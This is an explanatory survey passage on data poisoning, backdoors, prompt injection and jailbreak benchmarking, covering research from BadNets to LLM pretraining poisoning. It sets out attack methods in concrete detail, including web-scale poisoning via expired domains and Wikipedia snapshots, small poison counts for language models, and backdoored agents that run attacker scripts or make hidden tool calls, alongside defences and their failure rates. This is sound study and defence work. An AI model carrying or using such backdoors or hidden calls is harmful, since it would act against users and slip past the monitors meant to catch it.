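One poisoned image failed when the victim retrained all the layers of a small CIFAR-10 network. The early layers adjusted until the poison's features returned to its own class, and the target's features did not move with them. The attack worked when the attacker used about 50 poisoned images made from different base images and blended a copy of the target into each one at 30% opacity. It succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the bases were dogs, with about 0.1% of the training set poisoned. For aeroplane targets, the success rate was 53% on random ones and 70% on those that the network had classified with the least confidence.

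The blended copy makes the changes to these images easier to notice than those in the single poison. Where the bird is white and the dog is black, blending at 30% opacity changes a pixel value by 0.3, about ten times the usual L-infinity budget. A reviewer would probably still label the image "dog", but might notice something odd.

Feature collision also relies on knowing the victim's network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) calls it reliable in the white-box case but explains that other networks compute different features, so a collision in one may not be a collision in another. The paper proposes optimising the poisons against several networks at once.

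### Backdoors and their triggers

A backdoor needs both a change to the training data and a trigger in a later test input. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, consider a customer who pays another company to train a network and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on the customer's own test images. The dishonest trainer wants

C(x) = y on ordinary images, and

C(x with the trigger) = y*.

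The trainer copies some training images, adds the trigger to the copies, labels them y* and trains as usual. On MNIST, the trigger was one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in normal digits. For all 90 pairs of original and chosen digit, the network classified at least 99.9% of triggered images as the chosen digit, and its error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Another version of the attack, which made the network classify each triggered digit as the next one up, still worked when triggered images made up only 10% of the training set.

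Gu and colleagues then trained a traffic-sign detector on 8,612 US road images, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note. The table gives percentages.

| Trigger | All clean signs correct | Clean speed-limit signs correct | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest training) | 90.0 | 88.3 | |
| Yellow square | 89.3 | 82.9 | 90.3 |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1 | 76.3 | 94.2 |
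| Picture of a flower | 90.2 | 84.7 | 93.7 |

Average accuracy on clean signs barely changes, but accuracy on speed-limit signs falls by 3.6 to 12 percentage points. A customer who checked each class separately might notice the drop, but only by comparing the results with those of a network trained on unaltered data. The attack also worked outdoors. When the researchers stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

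Retraining didn't fully remove the backdoor. After a simulated victim adapted the US network to Swedish signs using only clean images, the network scored 74.9% on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A network trained without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the trigger was present.

Anyone who checked the data would notice that a stop sign with a yellow note on it was labelled "speed limit", so this attack suits outsourced training. Later backdoors avoid this problem by using correctly labelled images and fainter triggers, such as alternating light and dark bands across the picture.

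### Getting poisoned data into a web-scale dataset

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker can already place data in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to download the pictures themselves. When a domain name on the list expires, anyone can buy it and serve different pictures from the same addresses.

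In "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical", Carlini et al. estimated that $60 would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of captioned images. That is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. They bought a few of the domains listed in each of ten datasets, served no images from them, and over six months logged more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

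An attack can succeed with far fewer than 40,000 pictures. Carlini and colleagues simulated one on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The model trained on this copy gave one chosen image the wrong label in 60% of trials. In another test, the attack made a safety filter flag a harmless image as indecent in more than 90% of trials. An attacker can't edit the captions, so the researchers had to find pictures whose existing captions suited the attack, on domains that could be bought for a total of $1,000 or less.

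Wikipedia has a different weakness, because training sets use periodic snapshots of the site and the snapshot program visits articles in a predictable order. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but an attacker could edit an article just before the program reaches it, so that the snapshot captures the edit first. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles could be poisoned this way. They expected a real attacker to poison far fewer, because of bans and limits on editing.

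### Does a larger language model need more poison?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 260 billion tokens. By comparison, 0.1% of that training data would be about 155,000 documents of typical length. Larger models train on more text, so they would be safer if attackers had to poison a fixed share of it.

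The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and the others on about 10 or 40. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

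The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in later stages of training. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an already trained model, to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000, probably because the trigger never appears in the clean data, so adding more of it doesn't counteract the poisoned examples. In attacks on general accuracy, by contrast, every clean image reduces the effect of the poisoned ones.

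The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour. Other fine-tuning experiments also find thresholds in the number of poisoned examples, but at different levels. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) reports a threshold near 50 for a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that make a software agent issue hidden tool calls. None worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up 49% of the data, but they often worked from about 1,000.

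Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), the backdoor makes a model answer in German when the user's name is Michael. With 30,000 training examples in total, the model answered in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the examples were poisoned, but never when all of them were. The clean examples involve other names or no name, and without them the model apparently doesn't learn to connect the behaviour with Michael.

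*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token pretraining set, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor still made an agent download and run an attacker's script when a file path contained the word "anthropic". Such a path could occur naturally on the victim's machine, so the attacker would not have to plant the trigger.

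The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. The rate was 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion, although all three models had trained on the same amount of text. Counting any success in 32 tries makes the attack look more reliable than it is on a single try, since a rate of 92.7% is possible when as few as about 8% of single tries succeed on average. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model's rate over 32 tries was 10.5%.

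The attack also used far more poisoned text than the gibberish experiment, about 100 million tokens compared with 420,000. The largest model still ran the command occasionally when the poisoned share was 0.0005%, or 500,000 tokens. Backdoors can therefore survive later training on clean data, but it is unclear how few documents would be enough to plant a reliable backdoor of this kind.

### What practitioners meet, and whether curation is enough

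Industry surveys cited by Cinà and colleagues rank poisoning as the largest concern about deploying machine learning, though this measures worry more than experience. Cinà and colleagues also list real incidents. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive language from its users, and extremists uploaded pictures of portable ovens labelled "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. Both systems took in material from the public with little checking.

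There is less evidence of attacks on large training sets. Carlini and colleagues knew of none in 2023. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and begun to serve different pictures, and found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements. The idea of poisoning training data has since attracted activists, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft warn that poisoned datasets and downloaded models can make coding agents run malicious code.

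Careful developers choose and check their data, which is a good reason to expect few successful attacks on a carmaker that photographs its own road signs. Hu and colleagues reason similarly when they assume that the data for later training stages is usually private and safe. The argument is much weaker for pretraining, because nobody can inspect billions of web pages by hand. Checking labels also doesn't stop an attack like feature collision, where the labels are right. And a developer with clean data may still start from a downloaded network that someone else has poisoned, as the Swedish sign experiment showed.

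### Defences and how far they hold

Some defences protect the data before training starts. The publisher of a list of web addresses can add a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short code that changes with any change to the file. Six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues studied now include these hashes. Checking downloaded pictures against them stops the expired-domain attack but also rejects pictures with harmless edits. A strict check would discard 1.8 million of the 2.9 million pictures still online from one 2018 collection because they don't match the original files. For Wikipedia, holding each snapshot for a day before release would let editors catch about 90% of the vandalism they eventually revert, compared with 50% after five minutes. Neither method helps with an ordinary web page that was malicious from the start.

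Other defences look for suspicious examples. Removing examples that lower accuracy, as Reject On Negative Impact does for spam, fails against feature collision because the poisoned examples hardly change accuracy. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) compares an image with its nearest neighbours in feature space. A poisoned frog stands out because its neighbours are aeroplanes, although a large enough group of poisoned frogs could become one another's neighbours and escape detection.

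Text is harder to filter. Hu and colleagues wrote much of their poison as ordinary technical documents, with no fixed format to search for. *GhostBusters*, by Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, describes experiments in which one model's unwanted traits passed to another through training data even after researchers had removed the documents that obviously displayed them. The paper's own method, however, identified the planted trait in a controlled test.

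A developer can also try to remove a backdoor by training further on clean data. This slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted in another model, but further training can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) first taught agents to consult an outside service that the attacker controlled. The agents hardly ever did so until the developer began reinforcement learning with clean data and rewards. Because the service gave correct answers, using it earned rewards, and the backdoor's success rate rose from at most 0.2% to between 40% and 98% on the kinds of task used in training.

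The remaining option is to monitor the finished model. When Zhang used language models as auditors, only 4.5% of their alarms were correct. *SilentCall* reports a much better detector for hidden tool calls, which caught every malicious call in a test of about 10,000 and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones. If only one call in 10,000 were malicious, this detector would still raise about 173 false alarms for each real attack.

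## Hard cases that fall under several categories or none

A poisoning attack may have an L-infinity limit on its perturbations, and a backdoor may be triggered by a rotation, so one attack can fall under several categories. The table classifies eight cases, most of which fit at least one category poorly. An attack is causative if it influences training and exploratory if it doesn't.

| Case | Kind of change | Intent | Influence | What strains |
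|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled poison, at most 8/255 per pixel value | L-infinity, on training images | Intended | Causative | Kind of change: the misclassified test image is unaltered |
| Backdoor triggered by rotating a sign | Geometric, plus false labels | Intended when planted | Causative, with a trigger at test time | Intent: an accident can supply the trigger |
| Adversarial patch | Few pixels (L0), changed a lot | Intended | Exploratory | Kind of change: sparse in L0 but easy to see |
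| Universal perturbation | Usually L2 or L-infinity | Intended | Exploratory | Little, but no column shows that one perturbation works on many images |
| Accidental label errors | None to the images | Unintended | No attacker | Influence: the fault is in the training data all the same |
| Model that keeps learning from its users | Whole new inputs | Often mixed | Causative, exploratory or both | Influence: test inputs become training data |
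| Word substitution in text | Number of words replaced | Intended | Exploratory | Kind of change: text has no natural pixel norm |
| Hidden instruction in a web page | Added text of any length | Usually intended | Exploratory | Kind of change, and the definition of an error |

### Patches and universal perturbations

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers part of a picture, such as a sticker on a stop sign. On the car's 32-by-32 crops, a patch of 7 by 7 pixels covers less than 5% of the image. But it can change 147 colour values by up to 1 each, giving an L2 length of up to 12.1, about 24 times the usual budget. People notice the patch partly because its pixels are adjacent, but 49 scattered pixels would have the same L0 count. A limit on which areas the attacker can reach describes a patch better, and *The Attack Generator*, by Assion, Schlicht and colleagues, lists that limit separately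 from the norm.

A patch also replaces part of the picture instead of adding to it. If m is 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and q is the pattern, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m)x + mq,

and the perturbation is m(q − x). The same sticker therefore produces a different δ on every sign. The natural limits for a patch are its size and position.

Recorded cases suggest that visible attacks can work in the real world, at least where no person is watching closely, although Kotyan argues that they are hard to use because people notice and correct them. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, a US identity-checking service, found more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. In another case, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain.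 The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation. Serban and colleagues conclude more generally that small and large perturbations matter equally for security, because the machine can't distinguish between them.

A universal perturbation is a single δ that makes a network misclassify most images. The attacker solves

maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: the share of images x for which C(x + δ) ≠ y.

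A universal perturbation, a single δ added to every image, fits the norm categories well. Finding one is harder than attacking each image separately, because the same δ has to work for all of them. If a network truly withstands every perturbation within ε on 60% of images, no universal perturbation within ε can cause errors on more than 40%.

Universal perturbations pose a different practical danger because an attacker can compute one in advance from sample images and apply it to pictures that don't exist yet. Vassilev and colleagues add that such perturbations often work on networks with other designs. Kotyan records universality under a separate heading, the scope of the attack. Assion and colleagues include an intermediate scope for perturbations that work only in certain conditions, such as on snowy days.

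### Words and hidden instructions

A program usually stores each word as its position in a list whose order has no meaning. Replacing word 500 with word 501 may change a sentence completely, so L2 and L-infinity distances between these numbers are useless. An L0 count still works, because it can limit an attacker to replacing, say, two words.

Suppose a film review has 20 words and each has ten possible replacements. There are 200 ways to replace one word and 19,000 ways to replace two, so a program can test every one. If all 20 words can change, there are about 7 × 10²⁰ versions.

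Keeping the correct label is harder. Changing "a good film" to "a fine film" leaves the review positive, but changing it to "a bad film" makes it negative, and both changes have an L0 size of one. A brightness change of 1/255 is harmless almost anywhere in a photograph, whereas changing even one word can change the correct label of a text. Attackers and defenders therefore need a rule about meaning as well as a limit on the number of changed words. Vassilev and colleagues cite work that tries to formalise this as "semantic robustness".

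A hidden instruction in a web page is further from the image case. A language model reads the page while carrying out a user's task, and the instruction leads it to do something else. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. It is possible because the model receives its instructions and the material it works on through the same channel. The attacker is usually a third party, and the victim is often the user.

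The definition of an adversarial example can be extended to cover instructions added to a web page that a model reads. Let x be the user's request together with the original page, and let y be the task the user wanted. An added instruction is adversarial if it changes what the model does but not the correct behaviour. However, added text may also contain facts that should change the result. If a shop's page gains a line saying the shop closes on Mondays, a good summary should mention it. The perturbation set therefore can't include every possible addition.

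The intent is not always clear. A web page may ask its human readers to send an email to confirm a booking, and a model acting on a user's behalf may follow the request. The result could be the same as in an attack, even though nobody attacked the system.

### When training and test data overlap

The correctly labelled poison has an ordinary L-infinity budget, but it applies to training images. The unaltered test image is not an adversarial example, but the poison may be one. In a feature-collision attack, the attacker alters a picture of a dog so that its internal features in a network nearly match those of a picture of a fish. A network that computes those features but has not trained on the altered picture would probably label it "fish". The same file can therefore be an evasion attack against a trained network and a poison for a network that later trains on it. To describe the poison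 fully, researchers must also state how many training images the attacker may alter.

The rotation backdoor falls under more categories. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a few stop signs, rotated by 45 degrees and labelled as 20 km/h speed limits, to about 39,000 photographs of German traffic signs. Four rotated signs, 0.01% of the training set, made the network classify 69% of stop signs at that angle as speed limits. With about 20 images, or 0.05%, this rose to 90%. Accuracy on ordinary signs stayed within 0.1 percentage points of the original 97.7%.

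A person can still read a stop sign at 45 degrees, so the rotated sign is also a geometric adversarial example. An attacker facing an unpoisoned network has to search for an angle that causes an error, but here the attacker chose both the angle and the wrong answer in advance. The attack also works at a range of nearby angles, which makes it easier to trigger on a real road.

Training on randomly rotated images helped only at the angles it covered. With ten poisoned images and random rotations of up to 45 degrees, the success rate of the 45-degree trigger fell from 79% to zero, but that of a 90-degree trigger rose from 86% to 94%. In a test with signs of many classes, the same training shifted the vulnerable range for a 30-degree backdoor from 25–45 degrees to 65–80 degrees. Training on every angle removed the backdoors, but Wu and colleagues say this usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

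Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. Attackers usually do control both, but if a backdoor is triggered by a rotated road sign, a lorry that bends the signpost can set it off without the attacker. The backdoor was planted deliberately, but the failure happens when it does by accident. Control of both phases isn't unique to backdoors either, since the attacker who hid floods from a network traffic detector also acted during both training and testing.

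Label errors are hard to classify because they do harm through training but involve no attacker. If an annotator gave the same wrong label to four signs that all leaned at 45 degrees, the network would learn the same error that Wu and colleagues taught theirs. Random mistakes are unlikely to line up this way, but the pattern is more plausible if an annotation tool displays tilted signs badly and leads everyone to choose the same wrong class. "Causative" and "exploratory" describe attacks, so strictly neither term applies, though the fault clearly entered the system through the training data.

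A model that keeps learning from its users blurs the distinction between training and test data, because each message is a test input when the model answers it and a training example when the next update uses it. Besides Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Vassilev and colleagues describe two cases: spammers sent millions of emails to corrupt Gmail's filter, and someone submitted variants of a ransomware program to the malware service VirusTotal until it misclassified them. All three attacks relied on the system updating itself after release.

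One way to classify such a failure is to ask whether it would still have happened if the developer had frozen the model's parameters before the attacker's first message. Tay would not have learned its new language, so that attack is causative. Spam that gets past a filter on arrival is exploratory, but the same message can also be causative if the filter later trains on it.

The frozen-parameter test also separates training from other kinds of memory. Some language models look up documents in a database before they answer, and a malicious document there can affect answers for months. This attack is commonly called knowledge-base poisoning, but the test classes it as exploratory because the model's parameters never change. Vassilev and colleagues list it under indirect prompt injection.

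### Are the three questions independent?

As the taxonomy stands, they are not. Influence describes what an attacker can reach, so an unintended failure can't have a value for it. The questions become independent if influence is replaced by the place where the fault entered. Every combination then has a plausible example:

| | Intended, test input | Intended, training data | Accidental, test input | Accidental, training data |
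|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change in a norm | Noise from projected gradient descent | Poison limited to 8/255 | Sensor noise | One faulty camera took all the photographs of one class |
| Geometric change | A vandal tilts a sign | Rotation backdoor | A lorry tilts a sign | Tilted signs share a mistaken label |
| No change to the image | Someone uploads a photograph known to fool the network | False labels | Old, half-shaded sign | Label errors |

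The categories still affect one another in practice. An attacker who can write false labels has less need to alter pixels, so a limit on pixel changes matters most when someone else assigns the labels. Attackers commonly lack control over labels in malware detection, where they can submit files to a shared service but antivirus software labels them.

Research has covered some combinations of categories more than others. Assion and colleagues observe that early attacks were mostly white-box and targeted, with Lp limits. They propose treating an attack as a set of interchangeable parts, so that each new part, such as a new measure of similarity, yields many new attacks. Options within one part can also overlap, as when an attacker wants a change to be both small in a norm and undetected by an automatic detector.

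Geometric poisoning is one of the less studied areas. Wu and colleagues mention one earlier paper that suggested using rotation as a trigger, for three-dimensional point data. They chose rotation themselves because a sign keeps roughly the same tilt as a car approaches, while its apparent size keeps changing. Other transformations could also work in principle.

The gap matters because defences often assume one kind of change. Wu and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct a hidden trigger, on four rotation-backdoored networks, and it detected none of them. STRIP, which inspects inputs as they arrive, caught at most about 10% of rotated triggers while rejecting 10% of ordinary images, so it did no better than chance.

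A systematic labelling mistake in training data can produce the same model as an attack, but security researchers have little reason to study accidental faults.

### How NIST's 2025 taxonomy differs

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Their taxonomy has one branch for predictive AI, such as a sign classifier, and another for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

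For the rotation backdoor, this gives a predictive system, an attack at the training stage, and the goal of making the system give a wrong answer of the attacker's choice. The attacker controls some training data and its labels, and needs no knowledge of the network. The three classic categories record only part of this. They also have no place for several attacks in NIST's taxonomy:

- An energy-latency attack makes a model slow or expensive to run, even if all its answers are right.
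- A privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data.
- An attacker with model control edits the parameters directly, without touching training data or test inputs.
- An attacker with source-code control changes the training program or a library it uses.

Kotyan's survey covers some of these under its other headings.

The generative branch adds the goal of misuse, which means trying to get past the restrictions a model's owner has placed on it. It also adds a capability called resource control, the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read. Resource control describes the hidden instruction much better than "exploratory", which covers both the user typing the request and the stranger who wrote the page.

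NIST's scheme makes fewer distinctions between changes to the input. Its glossary defines a backdoor pattern as "a transformation or insertion", which puts a 45-degree rotation and a yellow sticker in the same class. Norms appear in its descriptions of particular attacks but not among its five criteria, so noise of 1/255 and noise of 64/255 get the same classification. NIST also leaves out accidental failures, which the classic categories include.

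NIST's first criterion, whether a system is predictive or generative, can be hard to apply. Vassilev and colleagues note that people also use generative models for predictive tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. A word substitution that fools a chatbot doing this job could go in either branch.

NIST's list of attacker capabilities is more useful to a company deciding who may edit its data, code and reference documents, while a researcher comparing two defences needs the perturbation norm and budget.

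### Images and language models as measurement problems

A norm-bounded image test sets in advance what the attacker may change and what the right answer is, so a program can count the errors. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

Much of their argument concerns jailbreaks, inputs meant to get a language model past its safeguards. An image attack needs a limit on how much it changes the image, because a network should change its answer when a cat is replaced with a dog. A language model is never supposed to give a harmful answer, whatever the input, so researchers have no obvious reason to limit the input. But some successes are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat harmful text that was already in the request. "Harmful" also has no formal definition comparable to C(x′) ≠ y, the condition for misclassification.

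Strong attacks on language models are also harder to find. Automated attacks on images use gradients to find stronger adversarial examples than people could. Text is discrete, and Rando and colleagues report that people still find stronger attacks on language models than programs do. Surviving every automated attack is therefore a weaker test for a language model than surviving AutoAttack is for an image classifier. Developers may also update a commercial model without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

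Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much a jailbreak's success rate depends on how success is judged. They ran eight attacks on three small open models with the same 50 requests. One attack, which translated requests into less common languages, succeeded in 96.0% of cases when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. When a language model judged whether the answer was specific and convincing, the rate fell to 2.7%, and the attack dropped from first of the eight to last.

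The researchers read 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Those answers contained neither a refusal nor harmful help, so the phrase test was badly wrong for this attack. Nguyen and colleagues say that showing the other judge was right would need independent labels for each answer.

An attack's success rate is also incomplete without the number of attempts, just as ε is incomplete without its norm. One attack puts the request inside a story, and another rewrites it repeatedly. On one model, the rewriting attack's success rate was 32 percentage points higher when it could produce up to 25 answers per request and the story attack only one. When both could produce five, the story attack's rate was 50 points higher. This change also cut the number of separate rewriting searches from five to one, so the limit on answers may not explain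 the whole reversal.

In 2024, *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* reported that these attacks had no standard tests and that papers used different criteria for success. A year later, Vassilev and colleagues listed several public benchmarks. Shared requests help, but Nguyen and colleagues' results show that researchers also need to agree on the judge and the number of attempts.

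Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the field looks worse only because it has moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could set artificial limits for text, such as an added prefix of fixed length, but have mostly chosen not to. The objection has considerable merit. Image robustness was easy to measure partly because its rules excluded most of what a real attacker can do, and even then many defences that looked strong failed when someone tested them properly. Another objection is that newer language models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but reply that worst-case security has barely improved.

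One recommendation is that researchers who want scientific understanding work on narrow, well-defined problems, like the one the Lp ball once provided. Hidden instructions may be a better candidate than jailbreaks because the attacker's goal is often a definite action, such as sending an email, and a program can check whether the model did it. The test still needs a realistic set of tools and documents, which takes a lot of work to build, and there is no natural limit on the text that an attacker may add.
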